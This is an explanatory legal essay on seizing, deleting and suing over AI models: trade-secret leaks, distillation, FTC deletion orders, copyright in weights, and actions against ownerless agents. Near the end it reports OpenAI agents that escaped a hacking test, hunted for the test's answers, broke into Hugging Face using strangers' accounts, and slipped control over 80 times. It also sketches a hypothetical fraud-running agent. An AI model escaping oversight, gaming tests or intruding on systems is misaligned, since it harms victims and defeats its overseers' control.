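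Mistral, a French AI company, did not try to get its model back in a similar case. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a strong model called "miqu" on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it, and jokingly suggested that the poster credit Mistral.

Once strangers have the weights, the developer may lose its legal claim to secrecy as well as practical control over them. The leading American case is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, which concerned the encryption that stops people from copying films on DVD. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which defeats that encryption, appeared on the internet. Andrew Bunner, a California programmer, was one of many people who reposted it. The association sued in December, arguing that DeCSS contained its trade secrets, and in January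 2000 a judge ordered Bunner and others to take it down.

The California Supreme Court dealt with the free-speech objections in 2003 and sent the case back. In 2004 a state appeals court lifted the order. It held that posting a secret online doesn't automatically end its secrecy, since a post may be so obscure or short-lived that the people who would value the information never see it. But DeCSS had spread quickly to an eager audience, so by the hearing in January 2000 there was probably no secret left to protect. The person who first broke the secrecy might still owe damages, but Bunner had only republished something that everyone interested could already get.

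Under *Bunner*, a laboratory has a short time to act after its weights leak. If someone posts a link to stolen weights on a little-known forum and the host removes the file an hour later, the trade secret has probably survived. A large model's size also slows copying. Someone with a home connection would need more than a day to download a model as large as Kimi K3, whereas DeCSS was so small that protesters could print similar code on T-shirts. But a popular torrent that stays up for a week would probably end trade-secret protection, as the LLaMA torrent probably would have if Meta had relied on trade-secret law.

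### Seizure before the secret spreads

Congress created a remedy for this short period in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(2), the owner of a trade secret can ask a federal judge to have property seized without warning the person who holds it. The seizure must be intended to prevent the "propagation or dissemination" of the secret. The remedy is civil, so the owner doesn't need a prosecutor, and the seizure doesn't transfer the property to the government.

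The judge may grant it only in "extraordinary circumstances", and the applicant must show all of the following with specific facts:

- An ordinary court order would not be enough, because the other side would evade or ignore it.
- Without a seizure, the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury.
- That injury outweighs the harm to the legitimate interests of the person targeted, and substantially outweighs any harm to third parties.
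- The applicant is likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the person took it, or conspired to take it, by improper means.
- The person actually possesses both the secret and the property the applicant wants seized.
- The application describes what to seize and, as far as is reasonable, where it is.
- With advance notice, the person would destroy, move or hide the material.
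- The applicant has not publicised the request.

Federal officers carry out the seizure, and the applicant may not take part. The court keeps the material. Before the hearing, nobody may connect a seized drive to the internet unless both sides consent. The hearing must normally take place within seven days. The applicant must post security and can be liable for a wrongful or excessive seizure.

Few companies have used ex parte seizure under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA). Pulido, Mitchell and Rieder (2026), in *DTSA Data Shows Hidden Value Of Ex Parte Seizure Filings*, describe it as "sparingly sought and rarely granted" over its first ten years. In one of the earliest cases, *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), a New York judge ordered a seizure after a man accused of taking client lists failed to appear in response to an earlier order. Some judges have been less careful. The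 law firm Finnegan (2020) found that the order in *Axis Steel*, a Utah case, cited no specific facts showing that the defendants would disobey an ordinary order.

Stolen weights in a friend's flat would be a strong case for this remedy. A thief skilled enough to take them could copy them again within hours of hearing about a lawsuit, and IPWatchdog (2021) advises applicants to emphasise such computer skills. A laboratory could also identify the file precisely and show that it was expensive to produce.

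Seizure is less suitable when the same weights are in a rented cloud account. The thief controls the account, but the storage company has the disks, so it is doubtful that the thief has "actual possession" of the property. Seizure is also hardly necessary if the company is reputable, because it will obey an ordinary order to lock the account and not tell the customer until the court does. The laboratory would do better to ask for that order. If the company ignores courts, its disks are likely to be somewhere federal officers cannot go.

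### Copying a model without its file

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* notes that access through the ordinary paid interface is enough.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University distilled an OpenAI model for less than $600. They used it to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses, then trained the smallest version of LLaMA on them. The researchers found that the resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions similarly to OpenAI's model. But it was much less capable in general, and a distilled model often performs worse than the original on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

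Companies now allege distillation on a much larger scale. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek built its R1 model partly from ChatGPT's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Seizure does little about this. No file has left the laboratory, and the questions and answers passed through accounts that the laboratory set up. It can close the accounts, but by then the other company has the answers. To get a trade-secret seizure order, the laboratory would have to argue that answers it sold to customers were secret, or that they revealed a secret about the model that produced them.

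Prosecutors might instead treat the distilled model as the proceeds of wire fraud, on the theory that the company lied about who it was to get the answers. Paying for them might not be a defence. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that someone who obtains money or property through a lie can be guilty of wire fraud without meaning to cause the victim a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers are property, and that weights trained on them "derive from" the fraud. Even if they succeeded, the owner could copy the distilled weights before federal agents arrived.

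A thief who expects a raid could also distil the stolen model, which means training a new model on its outputs, and store the new model elsewhere. Distillation takes much longer than copying a file and requires chips, so fast police action still helps.

### What a raid can still achieve

A seized server can contain evidence that exists nowhere else. Its logs may show who used the model and what they asked it to do, and its transfer records may show where other copies went. A developer can also give each customer a slightly different version of the weights, so that a leaked copy identifies the customer it came from. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark.

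Seizure also delays the operator of a large model, mostly because replacing the machines may take far longer than downloading the weights again. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as a compatible machine, and few individuals own one. Most people who want to use a model that size depend on a company that hosts it, so a government that persuades or compels the main hosts to drop it would cut off most of its users. The same action would achieve little against an image generator of a few gigabytes, which runs on a gaming laptop.

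The law can also deter people who wish to obey it, even when the weights are easy to find. In spring 2023, when anyone could download the leaked LLaMA weights, university researchers made a chatbot called Vicuna by training LLaMA further. Meta's licence did not let them pass on LLaMA's weights, so they published only the differences between the two models' weights and told users to get the original from Meta. A hospital or bank would presumably be at least as cautious about a model it knew a court had declared stolen.

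This deterrent needs a legal basis that still applies after the model is published. Someone who knowingly acquires a stolen trade secret can be liable, but after a leak as wide as the one in *Bunner*, there may be no secret left. A forfeiture judgment against one copy doesn't make it illegal to have another. To keep law-abiding users away from a model that is already public, a government would need a rule about the model itself, like Britain's new offence of possessing an image generator made to produce child sexual abuse images.

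## When can a court order a model destroyed?

A model deletion order is in personam, meaning it is directed at a person. The court orders the developer to delete every copy and can punish the developer for disobeying. The state doesn't acquire the model, and no officer needs to find the file. The order also covers copies that investigators don't know about, as long as the developer controls them.

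A destruction order depends on the developer obeying it, and it doesn't bind outsiders who already have the weights. In US federal courts, an injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and people who knowingly act together with them. It usually wouldn't bind a customer who downloaded the weights a year earlier.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has used this remedy most often. It first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" it (quoted in Mintz 2024). Cambridge Analytica had already gone bankrupt and did not defend itself.

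The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had switched on face recognition for most users by default and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had also used customers' photos to train face-recognition software for sale to businesses. Everalbum was still in business when it settled in January 2021 and agreed to destroy any "Affected Work Product" within ninety days. According to Mintz, the term meant "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the unlawfully collected data. Everalbum also had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains the reasoning. A model's abilities come from its training data, so deleting only the photos would leave the company with much of what it had gained from them.

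The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged many customers. A court order of February 2024 required Rite Aid to delete the images and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", and to ask anyone who had received the data to do the same. Rite Aid also agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. But it had bought the system from an outside supplier. Lee (2025) points out in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the order may not cover the model that made the false matches. If it doesn't, the supplier could go on selling that model to other shops.

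Lee counts at least nine FTC settlements after Cambridge Analytica that included model deletion. She distinguishes two grounds for deletion. The first is how a company obtained its data, and deletion on this ground resembles making a fraudster hand over the profits. The second is what a model does to people, and deletion on this ground resembles a product recall. The FTC has mostly ordered deletion on the first ground, but regulators and private litigants increasingly ask for it on the second.

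Model deletion is a drastic remedy with a thin legal basis. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices and doesn't mention models. The FTC can order a company to stop such a practice or ask a federal court for an injunction. Because the companies either settled or failed to appear, no court has had to decide whether the agency can impose deletion on a company that objects. An objecting company would probably cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money, partly because an injunction addresses future conduct. The FTC could answer that every further use of the model continues the original wrong.

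The FTC does not appear to have ordered any company to destroy a trained model since its leadership changed in January 2025. It has also cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, and Hogan Lovells expects it to demand evidence of consumer harm before bringing similar cases (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available (Law360, *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*). The FTC still orders companies to delete data, as it did in June in a case about a breach of student records (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

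On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The order forbids OkCupid to misrepresent its data practices. The FTC did not fine OkCupid because, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, it cannot do so for this type of violation. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of anything, says it deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, called this a step in the right direction but said the agency "should have never settled for less in the first place". Her complaint has some force, because a company loses little by breaking a privacy promise for the first time if the FTC can neither fine it nor take away the model.

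### Do weights contain copies?

Copyright owners have a firmer legal basis for seeking destruction. Under 17 U.S.C. § 503, a judge can impound infringing copies while a case is pending and order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition" in the final judgment. Unlike criminal forfeiture for copyright offences, this doesn't require a prosecutor. The section also covers plates, moulds, masters and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". A plaintiff can therefore argue that the weights are a copy of the work or that they are equivalent to a printing plate. Both arguments probably need evidence that the model can reproduce the work.

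When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models and training sets that incorporate its articles. No American court is known to have granted such a request.

The best-known settlement, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not require Anthropic to destroy a model. In June 2025, a federal judge held that training Claude on books was fair use, a defence to infringement, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated books and settled for $1.5 billion. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, subject to any duty to preserve evidence. These terms fit the ruling, because if the training was lawful, section 503 gives the authors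 who sued little ground for having the resulting weights destroyed.

If the training was unlawful, the court has to decide what the weights contain. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect American courts to take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work from its outputs is straightforward. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, including *Bartz*, but had no clients as of July 2026.) They find this approach unsatisfying as policy. Under it, the same weights could count as a copy of a famous song that the model recites on request, but not of an obscure novel from the same training set.

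European courts have split on the question. In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claims about training for lack of evidence that any of it happened in Britain, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. This mattered because an English court can order someone to hand over an infringing copy, and can then have it destroyed or forfeited to the copyright owner.

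Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so weights were not excluded merely for being data (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But an infringing copy must still be a copy, and she wrote that although training had altered the weights, "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

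A week later, a regional court in Munich reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models would produce the lyrics of nine songs when asked for the text or the refrain. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court concluded that training had fixed the lyrics in the weights, and that GEMA did not need to identify which weights held which song. According to CMS, GEMA had asked for an injunction, information and damages, but not for the destruction of the models. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

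The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against Suno, an American music generator whose models ran on servers in Germany. It compared the weights to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard detail and still count as copies, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that Suno must stop storing six songs as parameters in its model and stop offering that model in Germany. The judgment is not final and doesn't order Suno to destroy anything. But because nobody can simply delete six songs from a model's weights, Suno would have to retrain the model, alter it until it no longer reproduces the songs, or withdraw it from Germany.

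The London and Munich judges disagree about the law, but they also had different evidence. The Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics. Stable Diffusion, the model in the London case, seems to memorise relatively little. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues tested 350,000 of the images that appeared most often in its training data and recovered near-copies of only about a hundred. Under a functional test, the model might contain copies of those images but not of most of Getty's.

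Higher courts may settle the matter, though perhaps not soon. The judge in *Getty* gave permission to appeal because the point was new and could affect software generally, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, weights trained abroad could be infringing copies once someone imports them into Britain. A company that keeps its weights on foreign servers and sells access to British users might still avoid liability, since it imports no copy.

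The first generative-AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union may leave questions about training unanswered. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended on 3 November 2026 that it refuse to answer them because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the Hungarian publisher's articles. His advice, which the court summarises in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), does not bind the judges. Szpunar (2026) takes the view that training involves reproducing protected works, but he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

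### Personal data and intimate images

Data-protection authorities have had a similar argument about whether weights contain personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an authority can order a company to erase personal data or to stop processing it. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, and that the right to erasure therefore does not extend to the model itself.

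The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter line that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order the developer to erase the offending part of the dataset. Where that is impossible, it may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided that this is proportionate. No European authority is known to have ordered a developer to erase a large language model on this basis.

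Britain's new deletion orders are narrower. Section 102 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets a court that is sentencing someone for an intimate-image offence order them to destroy the image and take it down from the internet, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Disobeying the order is a crime. The order covers the image but not the software that made it, so an offender who had fine-tuned a model on a victim's photographs could delete every picture and still make more. To remove the model, the court would have to take the computer under a deprivation order.

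### When is destruction excessive?

The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" sets no minimum share of unlawful data. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model on ten million photographs and has no right to use 20,000 of them. The unlawful share is 0.2 per cent, and a model trained without those photographs would probably work about as well. The company gained very little by using them, but under a deletion order it would lose the entire training run. Lee objects that deletion is often a poor fit because the company could have trained a lawful model, so its gain should be measured against that model rather than against having no model.

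Deletion also affects people who did nothing wrong. Other businesses may have built products on the model, and a hospital could lose software it relies on because of a supplier's mistake. Lee argues that the burden can fall mainly on such users while the company at fault loses little.

Copyright law leaves room for these objections. Under section 503, a court "may" order destruction, and the congressional report on the 1976 Copyright Act explained that judges could choose another form of disposal to avoid needless waste. An English court must consider whether other remedies would adequately protect the copyright owner. German law bars disproportionate destruction and requires the court to consider third parties' interests. A court would have little difficulty ordering the deletion of a voice generator trained entirely on one singer's pirated recordings. It would probably not destroy a general-purpose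 model over a few thousand works out of many millions, particularly if the owners already license such works for money.

Money is a weaker substitute for deletion in privacy cases. People whose faces a company used without permission may never have been willing to sell, and the company can still use the model to recognise them after it has paid. A rich company may also treat damages as a late licence fee. These reasons justify keeping deletion available, but not ordering it for every model trained on some unlawful data.

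A court could order a less drastic remedy than destruction. The quickest is a filter that blocks the unlawful material in a model's outputs. A filter might satisfy an order about outputs, but it would not satisfy an order like the one against Suno, because the song or the face would remain in the weights. It is also nearly useless for an open-weight model, because anyone running the model can remove the filter.

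Another option is unlearning, which means training a model further so that it loses particular material. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch but unreliable. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods and found that the models kept on average 21 per cent of what they were supposed to have forgotten. Compressing the same models to four bits per number, a routine step, raised the figure to 83 per cent. Much of the material had evidently stayed in the weights.

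Retraining without the unlawful data is the only one of these methods that reliably removes the data's influence. It takes as much computing as the original training run, or nearly as much, and the developer must know which data to leave out. If a model is large and only a small share of its training data was unlawful, a sensible order might let the developer keep running the old model behind a filter for some months while it trains a replacement, then require it to delete the old one. Customers would keep their service, and the developer would pay to train a model without the unlawful data, as it should have done originally.

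### Checking that a model is gone

The FTC relies on a sworn statement to prove that a model has been destroyed, and nobody inspects the disks. This method costs almost nothing, and it has some value because lying in the statement is a crime, employees may report a lie, and breaching an FTC order can bring penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

Even a company's statements about deletion can leave gaps. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the OkCupid photos. Nine days later it gave Trahan's office its assurance about the models, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). The Next Web notes that Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and that nobody knows whether models derived from them survive elsewhere. Clarifai had received the photos twelve years earlier, which is long enough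 for several generations of derived models.

A more demanding court could appoint an auditor. The auditor would use the developer's training records, which normally show the data and starting weights for each run, to draw up a family tree of models, then search the developer's storage, backups and rented cloud accounts for every file on it. Digital fingerprints would miss fine-tuned versions, but the auditor could compare a suspect file's weights with the original's, number by number. A close match would suggest that the two are related, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly and models trained separately from scratch would not match closely.

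This comparison requires a copy of the model that the court wants destroyed. A neutral expert could keep one under seal until the audit ends. The court may need to preserve a copy anyway if the weights are evidence in another lawsuit. Comparing weights does not work for a distilled model, because its weights are entirely different from the original's. For such a model, the auditor would depend on the training records or on shared behavior, such as the same unusual mistakes.

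Deletion is easier to check if the developer has stored the weights only in encrypted form and kept the key in a tamper-resistant device. An auditor can then watch the developer destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. Destroying the key doesn't affect a decrypted copy that an employee took home, and no audit can prove that such a copy doesn't exist.

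Models derived from a tainted model are even harder to have destroyed when other companies hold them. The Everalbum and Rite Aid orders are broad enough to cover a model fine-tuned from a tainted one, but only if the company under order controls it. Rite Aid had to ask the recipients of its data to delete what they had made from it, but the order did not require them to do so.

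## Can the law act against an autonomous agent with no known owner?

A model deletion order works only if there is a developer to receive it, and sometimes investigators can't tell who started an AI agent that is running on rented machines. Customs officers who had a smuggler's ship but not the smuggler used in rem cases, which are brought against the property itself, and some legal scholars have proposed suing robots and software in the same way.

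### Proposals for suing the machine

In *Legal Liability for Artificially Intelligent “Robot Lawyers”*, Loy (2022) considers software that gives legal advice without a human lawyer checking it. Loy worries that a client who loses a case because of bad advice might have nobody to sue. The company offering the software may not count as the client's lawyer, product liability may not cover software because it is intangible, and relying on software that outperforms human lawyers may not be negligent. Loy would therefore let the client sue the software itself.

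The idea comes from admiralty, the law of ships. Someone harmed by a ship can acquire a lien on it, which is a claim that a court can enforce by selling the ship. Loy concedes that software has no inherent value for a lien to attach to, and suggests a lien on its revenue instead. But a robot lawyer's fees normally go to a company's bank account, so a client who can find the account can usually identify a company to sue instead.

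Loy's other model is the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999, which lets a trademark owner sue a domain name if the registrant is out of the court's reach or can't be found after a diligent search. The court can cancel or transfer the name but can't award damages. Loy would like a similar statute for robot lawyers, with damages added. The existing statute works well because every domain name has a registry that can carry out the court's order, whereas agents have no equivalent.

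*How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) starts from the rule that a robot is property, so someone injured by a robot today has to sue its owner, just as they would if a car had hit them. This can leave the injured person without a convenient court. In *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court treated jurisdiction over a thing as jurisdiction over people's interests in it. If a foreign company's autonomous truck hits someone in Montana, the truck's presence there may not be enough for a Montana court to hear the claim. Forfeiture largely avoids this problem because the dispute is about the property itself.

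Michalski proposes a new kind of personal jurisdiction, called "in robotam", with its own rules on matters such as where a robot is based. A successful plaintiff could seize the robot or take a share of its future earnings. Michalski also warns that if robots were treated as separate from their owners and plaintiffs could recover only from the robot, owners would have a reason to build cheap robots that hold few assets.

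He limits the proposal to physical robots because an algorithm may run in several places at once or move instantly, and it is hard to say whether a voice assistant on a million phones is one thing or a million. He also argues that people harmed by an online service have usually chosen to use it and could have agreed in advance where to sue. That second reason is weaker for agents that break into the computers of people who never dealt with them.

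### Is an agent like a ship?

*The China* (1869), a U.S. Supreme Court case that Loy cites, shows why ships appeal to these writers. The steamship China sank a brig off New York because its pilot made a mistake. Its owners argued that they should not have to answer for the pilot, since state law had required the ship to take one. The Court held the ship liable anyway, because the collision had created a lien on it. Like the pilot, an agent may do something its operator never intended, and a lien on the agent would spare the victim from proving that the operator was at fault.

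In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), Alexander, Simon and Pinard reply that in rem cases do not make a thing responsible for anything. Their examples are the 422 casks of wine and a 1941 case against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". In both, the court had authority to decide who could possess the goods, and its ruling bound everyone with an interest in them, including people it could not identify. Alexander, Simon and Pinard don't think the law can treat every future AI system as an object, and they expect that approach to become strained as systems grow more autonomous. But they don't regard in rem cases as a halfway stage towards legal personhood.

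Their account fits customs and forfeiture cases well. It fits American admiralty less well, because a ship can be liable there when its owner is not personally at fault. English law is closer to their view, since the House of Lords held in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1997) that a case against a ship is in substance a case against its owners. Even in America, the owner bears the loss when a court sells the ship. If an agent has no owner, making the agent liable adds nothing unless the agent controls something of value.

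American courts generally confine liens of this kind to maritime cases, so a legislature would have to create one for agents. It would also have to consider that arresting a ship works in practice because of five features, few of which an agent has.

When a marshal arrests a ship, its voyage stops because there is only one hull, but an agent's program, stored records and model can all exist in many copies, so seizing one copy may not stop the agent.

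A ship is also in one place at a time, and when it is in port, the local court can take control of it. An agent always runs on some physical machine, so it has a location of sorts, and if a single company hosts all of it, a court can send an order to that company. But the agent may have moved to a different machine by the time the order arrives.

Ships have a resale value, and a buyer at a court sale takes the ship free of earlier claims. The agent's program is probably worth little at auction, particularly if other people have copies. But a cryptocurrency wallet the agent controls may be worth a great deal, and a court can have that sold.

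Large merchant ships carry a permanent identification number, and national registers record their owners. Loy suggests that governments could require autonomous robot lawyers to register before they advise the public. Registration would help with businesses that want to operate lawfully, but not with an agent whose operator is hiding and so has no reason to register it.

Lastly, ship arrest relies on an owner who wants the ship back. An idle ship can cost its owner tens of thousands of dollars a day, so the owner's insurer normally offers security within days, and the ship sails while the parties argue about money. Arrest works mainly because it brings to court someone who can pay. The operator of a criminal agent would risk prosecution by appearing, and starting another copy would probably cost less than hiring a lawyer.

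An agent whose wallet holds substantial funds therefore meets the test of value, but meets the test of location only while it stays in one place. A self-driving lorry meets all five tests, but its owner is usually easy to find, so the victim has less need to sue the lorry itself.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 investigators dealt with an intrusion by agents whose operator they did not know. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company had removed the intruder, cancelled the affected credentials and told law enforcement. It still did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was commercial or open-weight.

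OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own, including an unreleased research prototype, and that they had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. They were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's security team had independently noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

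Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, the intrusion into Hugging Face involved some 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face could stop the agents without knowing whose they were because it controlled the machines they had entered. A court order naming the operator would have come too late to help.

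The agents had also used four accounts belonging to other people on other companies' services, two of them in the attack on Hugging Face. If prosecutors had tried to forfeit whatever they could trace before 21 July, they would mostly have found the property of strangers with a good innocent-owner defence, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's systems. Only OpenAI could switch off the prototype, and it came forward voluntarily, which a criminal would not have done.

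Once OpenAI had identified itself, lawyers had a known defendant and could bring ordinary lawsuits. Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue and asked for $100 million of computing instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). In September a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

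The nonprofit relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This weakens the case for Loy's proposal, at least in California, because a robot lawyer's client could more easily hold the company to account. But the section helps only a plaintiff who has found a defendant.

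California's attorney general followed with a suit on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, and orders to change OpenAI's conduct, which a court could not make in a case against a thing. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If so, some of the affected organisations may have relied on OpenAI to tell them whose agents had reached them. OpenAI replied that it had notified affected organisations and published a detailed technical report, and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. The incident also prompted bills on shutting down AI systems.

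### An agent may commit no crime

Forfeiture doesn't require a known owner, but it normally requires an offence, and most offences require a guilty state of mind. Federal hacking law covers people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying that he "would not be looking at" a hacking charge for these incidents under the present statute.

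Others think a prosecutor could prove knowledge in a later case. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known that its models might do this. That argument is persuasive as evidence of carelessness but less so as proof of a crime, because knowing that an agent might break into a computer is not the same as knowing that it is doing so.

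The law can act more easily against an agent with a hidden operator than against one that nobody directs. If an agent has sent fake invoices for months and someone has been withdrawing the money, a court can infer that a person committed fraud, and the government need not name that person in a civil forfeiture case. If the agent began sending fake invoices only after its operator died, there may be no offence and so no proceeds of crime to forfeit. The victims could still claim their money back, and companies could close the agent's accounts.

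### An agent on rented servers

Suppose an agent writes to small businesses, posing as their suppliers, and asks them to pay invoices. It runs on two rented servers in Virginia, which cost $4,000 a month in total. Its wallet contains $400,000, of which $250,000 is in a stablecoin, a company-issued cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. It also uses stolen passwords for business email accounts and a stolen key for a commercial AI model. Investigators believe somebody is behind it but do not know who.

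| Layer | Who can act | Order | What lets the agent restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | The hosting company | Search warrant to copy the disks and memory; the company then closes the account | Another host that accepts cryptocurrency |
| Stablecoins | The company that issues them | Seizure warrant; the issuer freezes the coins | A second wallet, or new income |
| Bitcoin | Investigators, if they find the key | Seizure warrant, then a transfer to a government address | A second wallet, or new income |
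| Stolen passwords and model key | The companies that issued them | Usually none; the companies cancel them | More stolen credentials, or an open-weight model |
| Domain name for email | The registry | Seizure warrant | A new name for a few dollars |
| Backup of the program and its records | The storage company, if investigators know of it | Search warrant | Any copy they missed |

The hosting company owns the servers and has a strong innocent-owner defence if it knew nothing of the fraud. Investigators want what is on the machines, so copying the data serves them better than forfeiting the hardware, and they have a reason to copy it before the company cuts the power. An agent that pays its own bills needs access to its wallet's key, so the key is probably on one of the servers.

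It makes sense to act on every layer on the same day. If the hosting company closes the account first, whoever is behind the agent has time to empty the wallet, and if investigators seize the wallet first, the servers may keep running until the end of the month. The credentials are the simplest layer to deal with, since the companies want to cancel them anyway.

Forfeiture then applies mainly to the $400,000. *Van Loon* suggests that code nobody can control may not be property, but whoever holds a wallet's key controls the coins in it. The sum is low enough for administrative forfeiture. If the owner is unidentified, CAFRA's 60-day deadline for sending them written notice starts only when the government identifies them.

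Software cannot own property or swear the oath that a claim requires, so any claim to the money has to come from a person or a company. If the case reaches court, the rules let the government question claimants about their identity and their connection to the property. An operator who claims the money would therefore have to reveal their role or risk a perjury charge by lying. More likely, only the defrauded businesses will come forward, and they can ask for the money through remission.

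The agent can come back if its operator kept a backup and money elsewhere. A forgotten wallet with $20,000 would pay for the same servers for five months. If there is no human operator, its return depends on whether it had already copied itself or paid for another server. Investigators might learn this from the seized disks, which would also show where the agent had sent money and data.

### Suing persons unknown

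A victim who can't wait for prosecutors can sue someone without knowing their name. In the United States, Microsoft has done this by suing John Does. English judges make orders against "persons unknown", whom the claimant must describe precisely enough to show who is included. In 2003 the publisher of the Harry Potter books obtained such an order against whoever had taken copies of an unpublished volume and offered them to newspapers.

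Courts have since applied the method to cryptocurrency. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), hackers had locked a Canadian company's computers, and its English insurer had paid $950,000 in bitcoin to have them unlocked. Investigators traced 96 of the coins to an address at the exchange Bitfinex. The High Court treated bitcoin as property and made an order freezing those coins. The order was useful mainly because it also covered the exchange, whose name and location were known.

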